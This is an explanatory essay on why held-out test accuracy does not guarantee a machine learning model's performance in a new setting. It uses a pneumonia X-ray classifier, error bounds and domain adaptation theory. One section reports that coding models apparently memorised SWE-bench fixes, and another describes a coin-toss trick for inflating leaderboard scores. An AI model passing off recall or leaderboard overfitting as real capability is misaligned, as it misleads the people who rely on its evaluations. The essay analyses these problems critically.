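# Why a good test score does not by itself justify deploying a machine learning model

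## What is the contract between people and a trained model?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers collect cases with the right answers and run an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until its answers closely match the ones supplied. Before anyone relies on the model, the engineers usually test it on cases they did not use to adjust it. If it gets enough of them right, people accept it for use, on the understanding that it will keep performing about as well. Some computer scientists and philosophers call this acceptance a contract between people and the model.

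The word "contract" is partly a figure of speech, because a model can't agree to anything. The obligations fall on the developers who offer the model and the buyers who decide to rely on it. The contract needs examining because the cases a model meets in use are never the ones it was tested on, and often come from a different place.

### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a large city hospital has 50,000 chest X-rays, each labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its engineers train a model on 40,000 of them (the training set) and set aside the other 10,000 (the test set, or held-out data). They keep all of a patient's X-rays in the same set, because otherwise the model might label a test image by matching the patient's ribcage to one in the training set. The model labels 9,200 of the test images correctly, so its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, is 92%. A smaller hospital in another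 region wants to know whether to install it.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a real experiment of this kind with 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At the two larger systems, they used 70% of the patients for training, 10% for choosing the model's settings, and 20% for testing.

Their figures show why an accuracy means little without a description of the cases behind it. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A useless program that answers "no pneumonia" to every image would be right on 98.8% of the NIH images and 65.8% of the Mount Sinai images.

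So accuracy depends on both the model and the distribution it is tested on. A distribution is how often each combination of input and label occurs, such as how many patients are elderly, how many images come from portable machines, and how many of those images show pneumonia. The source environment is the conditions that produced the training and test data, here the city hospital with its patients, scanners and record-keeping. The target environment is the conditions in which people will use the model, here the regional hospital.

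The two can differ in ways a buyer would not think to ask about. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out that hospitals draw different patients even when they apply the same admission criteria, that they measure with different equipment and habits, and that all of this changes over time. Labelling methods vary too. Software produced the NIH labels from the text of radiologists' reports, while people read the reports and assigned the labels by hand at Indiana University's network, the third system in the pneumonia experiment. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a study in which seven expert radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. A model reported as "92% accurate" therefore matches one hospital's labels 92% of the time.

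### Bottou's weak contracts

The word "contract" comes from software engineering. Léon Bottou, then a researcher at Facebook, applied it to trained models in *Two big challenges in machine learning* (2015), a keynote to a machine learning conference in Lille. He began with how engineers build things too complicated for anyone to keep in mind at once. A car designer picks a standard screw of known size and strength rather than designing its alloy. Programmers use modules the same way. A module's contract is its specification, the exact statement of what it does with its input, and someone who knows the specification can use the module without reading its code. Bottou thought this explained how software could grow so large. He compared the some 40 million lines of code in Microsoft Office with the about 30,000 parts in a car, though he granted that lines and parts are different measures.

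Some tasks have no precise specification. We can define mathematically what it means for a drawn shape to be all in one piece, and a simple algorithm can provably check it, but we have no such definition of a shape that depicts a mouse. Machine learning is useful for tasks like recognising a mouse because engineers can use a large quantity of data in place of the missing specification. However, nobody can prove that a mouse recogniser is correct without a specification to prove it against, so its makers can only measure how well it performs.

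Bottou gave the example of an invented product, DeepVisotron, whose contract is that it "detects 1000 object categories with less than 1% errors". The error rate refers to one specific test set and does not mean that the program errs at random on each picture. The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution of images changes.

He then compared two programmers who each reuse a component in an inventive way. The first runs a sorting routine on data stranger than anything its author had in mind, and the program works because the routine still sorts the data. The second runs a trained object recogniser on images that don't resemble the test images, and the program fails because the recogniser outputs nonsense. Bottou added that collecting new data and retraining may or may not help. He said that trained models offer "weak contracts". The regional hospital is in the second programmer's position,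 with the further difficulty that nothing crashes when the classifier is wrong. It still returns a label for every X-ray, in the same format as before.

This contrast is somewhat overstated, because a sorting routine also has conditions (the items must have a consistent order, for example), and Bottou conceded that specifications in real software sometimes omit something that matters. But a programmer can state the routine's conditions in a line and check them before using it. The condition that new images must resemble the test images is much harder to check, because the resemblance that matters depends on which features the model learned to rely on, and its makers often don't know which features those are.

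Bottou also described the contract that people would like to have. He said that recognising a concept means more than classifying well under a certain distribution, because a car photographed in an unlikely setting is still a car. Both hospitals want a pneumonia detector, but the city hospital has measured only the program's accuracy on X-rays from that hospital, which was 92%.

### The two tiers

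Bottou treated weak contracts as a practical obstacle to building large systems and to progress in research. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning* (ACM Computing Surveys, 2021), Spelda and Stritecky ask the more philosophical question of what justifies relying on such a contract. They credit Bottou and call the contract "fragile". On their account, it comes into effect once a model has reached an acceptable error on a test set. Its validity derives from that set, and it is sure to hold in future only if the data in use are sufficiently like the test data.

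They analyse this as two inferences, one stacked on the other. Both are inductive, meaning they go from observed cases to unobserved ones. They borrow two definitions from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz to state the exact form. In an inductive prediction, r% of the Fs observed so far have been Gs, so the next F will be a G with a probability of about r%. In an inductive generalisation, the same observation supports the conclusion that about r% of all Fs are Gs. The probabilities are subjective and express how confident the person drawing the inference should be.

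Spelda and Stritecky call the model's inference about single cases the second tier. Here an F is an X-ray, and a G is one that the model labels correctly. The model was right on 92% of the held-out images, so it will be right on about 92% of all such images.

The first tier is the human inference about environments. Here an F is a whole environment, and a G is an environment that has stayed uniform with the one behind the training and test data. Suppose the developer has already installed the classifier at ten hospitals, and eight of them were enough like the city hospital for the score to carry over. The regional hospital can then put the chance that it will also be enough like the city hospital at about 80%. A person has to make this uniformity judgement because the model has no way to assess it.

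Their Proposition 1 connects the tiers. The model's measured accuracy holds beyond the test set only if the human inference about environments also holds. The regional hospital can expect accuracy near 92% if it is one of the eight-in-ten cases, but otherwise the test score provides no estimate of the model's accuracy there.

There is also much more evidence for one inference than for the other. The 92% comes from 10,000 X-rays and the 80% from only ten hospitals. The first buyer of a new model has no earlier installations to go by.

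The strength of Proposition 1 depends on what "uniform" means, and the pneumonia experiment shows why that is difficult to define. Zech and colleagues measured their models by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is a coin toss, 1 is perfect). Their Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients, a clear drop. At Indiana it scored 0.756, and the gap from 0.802 was small enough to be due to chance. Yet Indiana's patients were on average more than 13 years younger than Mount Sinai's, and only 1.0% of their X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia. This evidence is limited, because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases and AUC does not directly depend on how common a disease is. Still, two places can apparently differ considerably without a clear drop in a model's score.

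Proposition 1 is too strong as a statement of fact if uniformity means having the same distribution, and close to true by definition if it means whatever likeness is enough for the score to carry over. It is most useful as a claim about what people are entitled to expect, which fits the paper's concern with justification. The regional hospital might install the classifier and be lucky, but it has no reason to expect 92% unless it has some reason to think that its patients, machines and labels are like the city hospital's in the respects that matter.

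Research on trust reaches nearly the same condition by different reasoning. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) hold that to trust a model is to believe that it will keep a particular contract while accepting the risk that it won't. They insist that people state the contract, since high accuracy is only one of the things people may want from a model. Equal treatment of patients of different races, for example, needs a different test. When trust rests on a model's test results, they argue, the model must be able to keep the contract and the evaluation must be trustworthy, which requires test cases that match the cases users will later bring to the model. *Human Induction in Machine Learning* places the second requirement, a trustworthy evaluation, in the first tier.

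The regional hospital would be in a better position if it had its own labelled X-rays. *Trust in AI* (2022) calls a contract "accessible" when people have a clear definition of the task and plenty of independent samples from the distribution the contract covers, so that they can measure the model's behaviour on that distribution directly. Without such samples before deployment, somebody has to judge the model's behaviour from indirect evidence.

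### Three claims in one score

"The classifier is 92% accurate" can mean any of three things, and people slide between them easily.

A good test score can mean that the model did well on the test cases, labeling 9,200 of 10,000 images correctly. Anyone with the images, the labels and the model can recompute that result, and it will remain true whatever happens at the regional hospital.

A good test score can mean that the model would do well on more cases drawn from the same distribution, such as next month's patients at the city hospital if nothing there has changed. This claim goes beyond the recorded results, and statistical methods can measure how far those results support it.

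Or it can mean that the model will do well where people use it. That is what the regional hospital is paying for, and it is the only one of these claims that requires judging how two environments compare.

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) use "internal validation" for estimating how a model performs in the population its developers drew on, and "external validation" for testing it on a different sample of data. External validation tests whether the result is reproducible if the new sample comes from a similar population, and whether the model is transportable if the sample comes from a different population or setting. Collins and colleagues object to calling the halves of a randomly split dataset independent, since both come from the same source. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*,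 developers of chest X-ray algorithms often test them only on images from the same population sample as the training images. A high score on such a test is evidence about more cases of the same kind, but it doesn't answer the regional hospital's question.

One successful test at another site does not establish that a model will work in a new environment. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external validation a snapshot of one place, period and group of patients. If the regional hospital tests the classifier on its own recent X-rays and gets a good result, it has evidence about the kind of cases it sees now. Next year's patients, or those seen after the hospital replaces its scanners, are a new target environment.

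The questions about a test score concern two claims, one about more cases of the same kind and one about performance in use. What a held-out score establishes, and with what margin of error, concerns the first. Spelda (2024) returns to that claim in *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?*, asking what makes learning possible when all the observations come from one fixed distribution. The problem of induction bears on both claims because it applies to every step from observed to unobserved cases, though Spelda and Stritecky aim their charge of circular reasoning at the judgement about environments. The record of how scores have carried over also bears on both, because researchers have retested models on new cases of the old kind and in new places. The remaining questions concern performance in use. They include why no test set can show that it resembles the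 place of use, whether training on several environments makes a model safer to move, and whether to defend a deployment as the best option available instead of as reliable, as Spelda and Stritecky propose. They also include what happens when users, attackers or the model itself react to being part of the system (Bottou's keynote included such feedback loops), and what evidence is enough to go ahead.

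## What does a held-out test score establish?

A model's score on its own training data can be useless for predicting how it will perform on new data, because a large neural network can fit almost anything. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a network trained on white noise will fit its training sample very well and then fail on new samples. Engineers therefore use the holdout method, which means setting cases aside and scoring the finished model on them. This leaves less data for training, but it gives them an estimate of the model's performance on new data, with a margin of error they can calculate without knowing how the model works.

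### From a score to a margin of error

The calculation relates two quantities, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write as follows. The empirical error of a model f is its average error on the n test cases:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. For a classifier, ℓ can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so R̂ is the share of test cases the model gets wrong. The city hospital's classifier has an empirical error of 8%.

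The expected error is the average over all the cases that the same distribution could produce:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can observe R, because that would take an unlimited supply of X-rays. But each test case is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R, so over many tosses the share of "wrong" results is probably close to R. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the probability of a large gap between the two. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the model is wrong on case i and 0 if it is right. We want to limit the probability that R̂ exceeds R by a margin ε or more.

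1. Pick any positive number s. R̂ exceeds R by at least ε exactly when e^(s·Σ(Zᵢ − R)) is at least e^(snε). The chance that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level, so the chance we want is at most e^(−snε) times the average of e^(s·Σ(Zᵢ − R)).
2. If the cases are independent, that average is a product of n separate averages, one per case. Each of them is at most e^(s²/8), because Zᵢ always lies between 0 and 1.
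3. The chance is therefore at most e^(−snε + ns²/8). The choice s = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2nε²).

The same argument covers a score that is too low, which doubles the total: the chance that R̂ and R differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Call this chance δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two errors differ by at most

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For a classifier that gets 95% of 10,000 test cases right, with δ set to 0.05, the margin is the square root of ln(40)/20,000, or about 1.4 percentage points either way. The range is therefore 93.6% to 96.4%. The city hospital's 92% has the same margin, because the score doesn't appear in the formula. This also makes the bound cautious, since it has to hold even for a model that is right half the time, whose score varies most by chance. For a model near 95%, the usual textbook approximation gives a margin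 of only about 0.4 points.

The 95% confidence applies to the procedure, not to the particular result. Grote and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the test cases. At most one test set in twenty would give a score more than 1.4 points off, but the engineers can't tell from the score whether theirs is one of them.

### What has to be true

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient for treating the empirical error as an estimate of the expected error: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are i.i.d. (drawn independently from one fixed distribution), and there are enough of them. Reading the score as the share of correct diagnoses also requires the labels to be right.

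The simplest way for a test set to lose its independence from the model is for some of its cases to leak into the training set. Suppose a classifier is really 90% accurate, but 2,000 of the 10,000 test images were also in its training set and it has memorised them. It will get all of those right and 90% of the rest, for a score of 92%. Testing it on more images with the same proportion of leaks would still give a score of about 92%, and the larger sample would make the engineers more confident in that wrong figure.

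The i.i.d. condition can fail because some cases are related. If the 10,000 images came from 2,500 patients with four images each, and the model was always right or always wrong about all four, the hospital would have only 2,500 independent results, and the margin would be 2.7 points. Selection causes a different problem. If the engineers dropped every X-ray that the radiologists found hard to read, the score would be a good estimate of accuracy only on easy X-rays. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that weaker assumptions sometimes suffice, such as a random sample from an existing population or, for data collected over time, a process whose statistical behaviour stays constant.

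How many test cases are enough depends on what people want to know. With 100 cases, the margin is 13.6 points, and halving it takes four times as many cases because the margin shrinks with the square root of their number. Even a large test set can have too few cases from an important subgroup. If only 400 of the hospital's test images came from portable machines, the margin for those images alone would be 6.8 points.

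If some labels are wrong, the bound still holds, but for agreement with the labels rather than with the patients' true diagnoses. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that scores 95% could be right about 90% to 100% of the patients, depending on whether it repeats the labellers' mistakes or avoids them. That uncertainty is several times the sampling margin, and collecting more X-rays with the same labelling process does not reduce it. Expert radiologists often disagree about pneumonia, so the share of wrong labels may well be higher than 5%.

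### Using the same test set again

The formula applies to one model scored once, but in practice people try many. *Dataset splitting*, course material from the University of Cambridge, describes a student with 100 test cases whose method scores 64%, then 62% after a change of settings, and finally 77% on the eighth experiment. The student then stops and reports the 77%. If all eight versions were really 65% accurate and their scores varied independently, at least one would reach 77% about one time in twenty. With fifty versions, this would happen more than one time in four.

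If someone fixes all k models before seeing any scores, the margin is simple to correct. The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by ε or more is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so 2e^(−2nε²) becomes 2k·e^(−2nε²), and the margin becomes √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ). With 10,000 cases, testing 1,000 models instead of one widens the margin only from about 1.4 points to about 2.3.

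The correction no longer applies once people choose models based on earlier scores, because the later models then depend on the test data. In an extreme case, someone submits 1,000 sets of coin-toss answers for the 10,000 X-rays without looking at the images. They reverse every set that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote. Each set now beats chance on these particular X-rays by about 0.4 percentage points on average, and the vote combines these lucky gains. The result would score about 60% on the test set but 50% on new X-rays.

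In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht analyse the general problem as a branching tree. After each submission, a model builder could get any of 10,001 scores, and might build a different next model in response to each. Correcting for every model that could have come up in 1,000 rounds gives a margin of about 68 points, which is too wide to be useful. Textbooks have therefore long advised researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end, and Grote and colleagues conclude that you can use it only once. Researchers have mostly ignored this advice. According to Hardt and Recht, popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

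Reusing a test set has mostly not caused the overfitting one would expect. The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions. Teams submit models repeatedly and see their scores on one set of held-out cases, but the final ranking depends on a separate set that the organisers use only once. If the teams had been fitting their models to chance features of the first set, their scores should have fallen on the second. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared results on the two sets in over a hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Researchers also collected new test images for well-known benchmarks (public test sets that many groups use to compare models). Models that scored higher on the old images generally did better on the new ones, even though the newer models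 had had more time to adapt to the old test set.

Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations. First, models resemble each other. A more accurate model rarely gets a case wrong that a less accurate one got right, so testing a thousand models gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Second, researchers tend to publish, and build on, only clear improvements over the previous best, so most small fluctuations in the scores don't influence later models. Competition organisers can enforce this habit with a procedure called the Ladder, in which they announce a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old best. The announced best score then provably stays close to the true one however the teams choose their models, although the guarantee is much looser than for a model scored once. Hardt and Recht don't think these mechanisms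 are a full explanation, and anyone who wants to cheat can still use the coin-toss trick.

The ranking of models is the main thing that has survived all this reuse. Moritz Hardt, whose book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) is about why benchmarks worked, argues in a summary for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. A reliable ranking helps a researcher choose between two designs, but it is less help to a hospital that needs to know how many pneumonias the better one will miss.

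### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Hardt also warns that models now train on so much web text that the people scoring them often don't know whether the training data included the test. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI programmers, shows what happens when this problem and bad labels occur together. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in public software projects. The model is given the report and the code, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model can't see, so these tests serve the same purpose as the labels on the X-rays.

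OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details missing from the problem description. One set of tests, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for features the model had not been asked to add.

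The audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 problems it examined, which is 59.4% of those problems but 16.4% of the full 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and models are especially likely to fail problems with unfair tests. The true share of faulty problems could be higher than 16.4%, since the auditors didn't examine the other 362. In particular, selecting problems that a model fails is a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

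OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers. It used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce either the original programmers' fix or specific wording from the problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred to a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description omitted. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score. The two faults make each other worse, because unfair tests lower the score of a model working only from the problem description, while a model that has memorized the original fix can pass them. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a higher score reflects better programming or better recall.

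OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. This time the reviewers did find lenient tests. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass. Neither benchmark was made carelessly. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. The formula would give a margin of about 6 points for 500 randomly drawn problems, but it would not reveal these faults.

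### The distribution in the formula

Suppose the city hospital has avoided all of these problems. Its labels are sound, its test patients are a random sample, and the engineers scored the classifier only once. They can then claim, with 95% confidence in the procedure, that its accuracy is between 90.6% and 93.4% on X-rays drawn the same way as the test X-rays. This strong result requires no theory of pneumonia or understanding of the model. It would hold even if the classifier relied on an irrelevant cue, such as a mark that one of the hospital's scanners leaves in the corner of the image.

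The result is narrow because the expected error R is an average over one distribution, the one that supplied the test cases. Hardt and Recht write that generalisation in this sense is about doing well on more data from the same source and is "decidedly *not* about doing well on data from other sources." A million test X-rays from the city hospital would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but the formula would still not account for the regional hospital's patients and scanners.

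## Why can a test set not show that deployment will resemble it?

Every case in a test set comes from the source environment. If the city hospital's X-rays would be the same whatever the regional hospital is like, they provide no evidence about whether the classifier will work at the regional hospital, no matter how many the engineers collect.

### Two possible hospitals

Suppose an extreme version of the classifier bases its predictions only on a mark in the corner of the image, not on the lungs. One of the city hospital's two scanners leaves this mark, and staff use that scanner mainly for the sickest patients. As a result, the mark appears on 95% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 5% of those without. The classifier predicts pneumonia whenever the mark is present, so it is 95% accurate. For simplicity, suppose also that half of the patients at each hospital have pneumonia.

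The regional hospital also has two scanners, and one of them leaves the mark. In world A, its staff assign patients to scanners the way the city hospital does, and the mark again matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. In world B, they send each patient to whichever scanner is free. The mark then matches the diagnosis in only 50% of cases, and the classifier does no better than chance.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of the test data D on someone's belief about which world is real:

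P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The last factor is the ratio of the test data's probabilities in the two worlds. The regional hospital's scanner rota has no effect on the X-rays in the city hospital's files, so the data are equally probable in both worlds and the factor is 1. Seeing the data therefore does not change the odds.

Suppose the regional hospital initially assigns an 80% probability to world A, perhaps because the classifier kept its accuracy at eight of the ten hospitals that installed it earlier. The hospital should then expect an accuracy of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. This is an average over the two worlds, and the classifier's actual accuracy would be either 95% or 50%. Testing it on a million city X-rays instead of 10,000 would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not change the 80% probability.

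Few classifiers are this crude, though researchers have found real ones that use similar shortcuts. The argument holds as long as the classifier might use some feature whose relation to the diagnosis differs between the hospitals, and a high test score doesn't rule that out.

However, source data can change the 80% if someone already has beliefs that link the two hospitals. Suppose the engineers see two possible reasons why the sickest patients go to one scanner. A national guideline might require it, in which case the regional hospital does the same and world A is certain. Or it might be the habit of one senior radiographer, in which case they give world A a 20% chance. They are 75% confident in the guideline, so their belief in world A is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 80%. They then check the X-rays from the weeks when the radiographer was on leave and find that the match was still 95%. If this result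 was certain under the guideline but had only a 10% chance under the habit, their confidence in the guideline rises to about 97%, and so does their belief in world A.

The city hospital's X-rays helped here only because the engineers already believed that a guideline would apply at both hospitals, and nothing in those X-rays supports that belief. That belief is a uniformity judgement, part of what Spelda and Stritecky call the first tier.

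### How far the error can move

The error at the regional hospital is the error at the city hospital plus a gap:

R_T(f) = R_S(f) + [R_T(f) − R_S(f)]

Here R_S is the expected error in the source environment and R_T is the expected error in the target. The test set estimates R_S, which is 5% in the example. The gap R_T − R_S is zero in world A and 45 percentage points in world B.

One way to limit the gap is to measure how different the two environments are. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of cases. The cases that the classifier gets wrong are one such set, so the gap can't be larger than this distance:

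|R_T(f) − R_S(f)| ≤ TV( P_S(X, Y), P_T(X, Y) )

In world B the distance is 45 points, equal to the gap. But this distance is between joint distributions of inputs and labels, so nobody can estimate it without labels from the regional hospital.

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, P(X), while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, the regional hospital might have more elderly patients, but a given X-ray would be just as likely to be labeled "pneumonia" at either hospital. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same X-ray has a different chance of being labeled "pneumonia".

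Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound with one term for each kind of change. Write η(x) for the probability that an X-ray x carries the label "pneumonia". Their first theorem, here with a distance term half the size of theirs, which the same reasoning allows, is

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + TV( P_S(X), P_T(X) ) + E_S |η_S(X) − η_T(X)|

The proof changes the hospital in two steps.

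1. Keep the city hospital's X-rays but label them as the regional hospital would. The error rises by at most the average change in η.
2. Keep the regional hospital's labelling and swap in its X-rays. The error rises by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs.

In world B, half of the X-rays carry the mark at both hospitals, so if we treat the mark as the classifier's only input, the distribution of inputs doesn't change. But an X-ray with the mark shows pneumonia 95% of the time at the city hospital and 50% of the time at the regional one. The bound is therefore 5% + 0 + 45% = 50%, which equals the true error at the regional hospital. The whole gap between the error rates at the two hospitals comes from the term that depends on target labels.

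The distance between inputs is also hard to estimate for real images. Two X-rays are practically never identical. Given 10,000 from each hospital, we can always find a set that contains all of one sample and none of the other, even if both samples came from the same place. Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only differences that matter to a chosen class of classifiers, H. For any two classifiers in H, they compare how often the two disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. Twice the largest difference is the divergence d. The bound becomes

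R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½d + λ, where λ = min over h′ in H of [ R_S(h′) + R_T(h′) ]

λ is the combined error of the single classifier h* that does best across both hospitals. The proof is short:

1. Whenever h is wrong at the regional hospital, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement at the city hospital.
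3. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement at the city hospital is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

The engineers can estimate R_S from labelled city X-rays. They can estimate d from unlabelled X-rays by training a program to guess which hospital each image came from. If even the best such program is barely more accurate than guessing at random, d is small. They can't estimate λ this way, because it includes an error at the regional hospital. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise finds that bounds across the field usually contain a source error, a divergence between inputs, and a further term that usually requires some labelled target data to estimate.

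If H contains only rules about the mark, then d is zero in world B and λ is 5% + 50% = 55%. Assuming that λ is close to zero would give a bound of about 5% for a classifier that is wrong half the time. Ben-David and colleagues expect labelling rules to differ little between environments in practice. They may often be right, but a hospital that relies on this expectation is making a uniformity judgement.

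The bound is also too loose to give a buyer a useful number. The full version adds a term for estimating d from a finite sample, and this term grows as the classifiers in H become more flexible. With 10,000 unlabelled X-rays from each hospital and simple linear rules based on nine measurements, that term alone adds about 57 points at 95% confidence. The theorem is useful because it identifies what a successful transfer depends on.

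### What unlabelled X-rays add

The regional hospital probably has thousands of X-rays that nobody has labelled for this purpose. Unlike the city hospital's test set, they come from the target environment, so they can be evidence about it.

Suppose a second cue, a cloudy patch in the lung, matches the diagnosis in 85% of cases at both hospitals. Suppose too that the cues are independent given the diagnosis, so that among patients with pneumonia, and among those without, the patch is equally common with and without the mark. The cues agree when both match the diagnosis or both fail to. They agree in 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5% of cases at the city hospital and in world A, but in 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 50% of cases in world B. A hundred unlabelled X-rays are enough to tell these rates apart, since the margin of error for a sample of that size is 13.6 points.

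So unlabelled data can show that something has changed, but the hospital needs another assumption to work out how the change affects the classifier. The cues would also agree half the time if the mark still matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases and the patch now matched it in only 50%. The classifier would then be as accurate as before. The hospital can calculate the accuracy from the agreement rate only if it assumes that the patch still matches the diagnosis as often as it did.

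Some changes cannot be detected from unlabelled X-rays, however many are collected. Suppose the city hospital records pneumonia when a radiologist thinks it is present, and the regional hospital records it only after a laboratory test confirms it. The two hospitals could have identical patients, scanners and image statistics, and the classifier's accuracy could still be much lower when measured against the regional hospital's records.

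Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, construct a similar case involving hospital records, using invented figures to demonstrate a possible mechanism. Their model predicts a patient's deterioration only from whether a clinician took some action out of concern, such as ordering a test. Half of the patients deteriorate. One group of clinicians judges correctly 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, but both take the action for half of their patients. The model is therefore 90% accurate with the first group and 60% accurate with the second. A hospital that monitored only how often clinicians took the action would see no difference between the groups.

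Even a visible change in the inputs can be compatible with different accuracies. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves this by comparing covariate shift with label shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Suppose a classifier answers "pneumonia" whenever it finds fluid around the lungs. At the city hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia. Fluid appears on 80% of X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 10% of X-rays from the others, so the classifier is 85% accurate. At the regional hospital, only 17% of X-rays show fluid.

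| If the change is | Share of patients with pneumonia | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| covariate shift | 30% | 83% |
| label shift | 10% | 89% |

Both rows fit the city hospital's labelled data and the regional hospital's unlabelled data perfectly. The paper shows in general that we can estimate an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if our assumptions about the shift, together with these two kinds of data, leave only one possible P(Y | X) at the target. So no method of estimating accuracy without target labels works for every kind of shift.

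### Why a better algorithm doesn't help

The bounds above describe a classifier trained only on source data. An algorithm that also trains on unlabelled target data might adapt to the target. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions that people make to justify this approach: that only covariate shift has occurred, that the two sets of inputs are close (a small d), and that some classifier in the chosen class does well on both. They proved that, without labelled target cases, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and just one of the other two assumptions.

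Their simplest example, adapted here to hospitals, shows that a classifier can fail in deployment even when the covariate shift assumption holds and the inputs are close. Suppose the city hospital's X-rays have brightness 1, 3, 5 and so on, and all come from healthy patients. The regional hospital's have brightness 2, 4, 6 and so on, and all show pneumonia. Any range of brightness contains nearly the same share of each hospital's images, so the inputs are close. No brightness occurs at both hospitals, so no X-ray has conflicting labels and the covariate shift assumption holds. Yet a classifier that is perfect at the city hospital is wrong about almost every patient at the regional one. The example is artificial, but the same image almost never turns up at two real hospitals either, so whatever labels we observe will be consistent with covariate shift.

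The same paper casts doubt on reweighting, a popular remedy in which engineers give more weight to the source cases that look most like the target's. It describes pairs of tasks with the same training data in which reweighting greatly improves the classifier for one task and badly damages it for the other. Another remedy is to train a model to use internal features that have the same distribution in the source and the target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which a model has such features and a low source error but still fails on the target. The scanner mark is another counterexample, because it appears on half of the X-rays at both hospitals and gives a 5% error at the city hospital but is useless in world B.

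These worst-case results prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the stated assumptions, but many algorithms may still succeed most of the time. Unlabelled target data can also help when the assumptions are stronger. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which such data provably reduces the number of labelled source cases that engineers need, although the total number of cases needed still grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

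### Shift tests and accuracy estimates without labels

Engineers have nevertheless built tools that use unlabelled data to warn of possible problems, and these can be useful as long as users understand the assumptions behind them.

A shift test checks whether the new inputs, or the model's outputs on them, have a different distribution from the old ones. One version is the program that guesses which hospital an X-ray came from, and another compares the model's confidence on the two sets of cases. A clean result can reassure the hospital only if it assumes that any harmful change would show up in what the test measures. Alarms are also hard to interpret, because many shifts are harmless. For example, a new image border could set one off without affecting any diagnosis.

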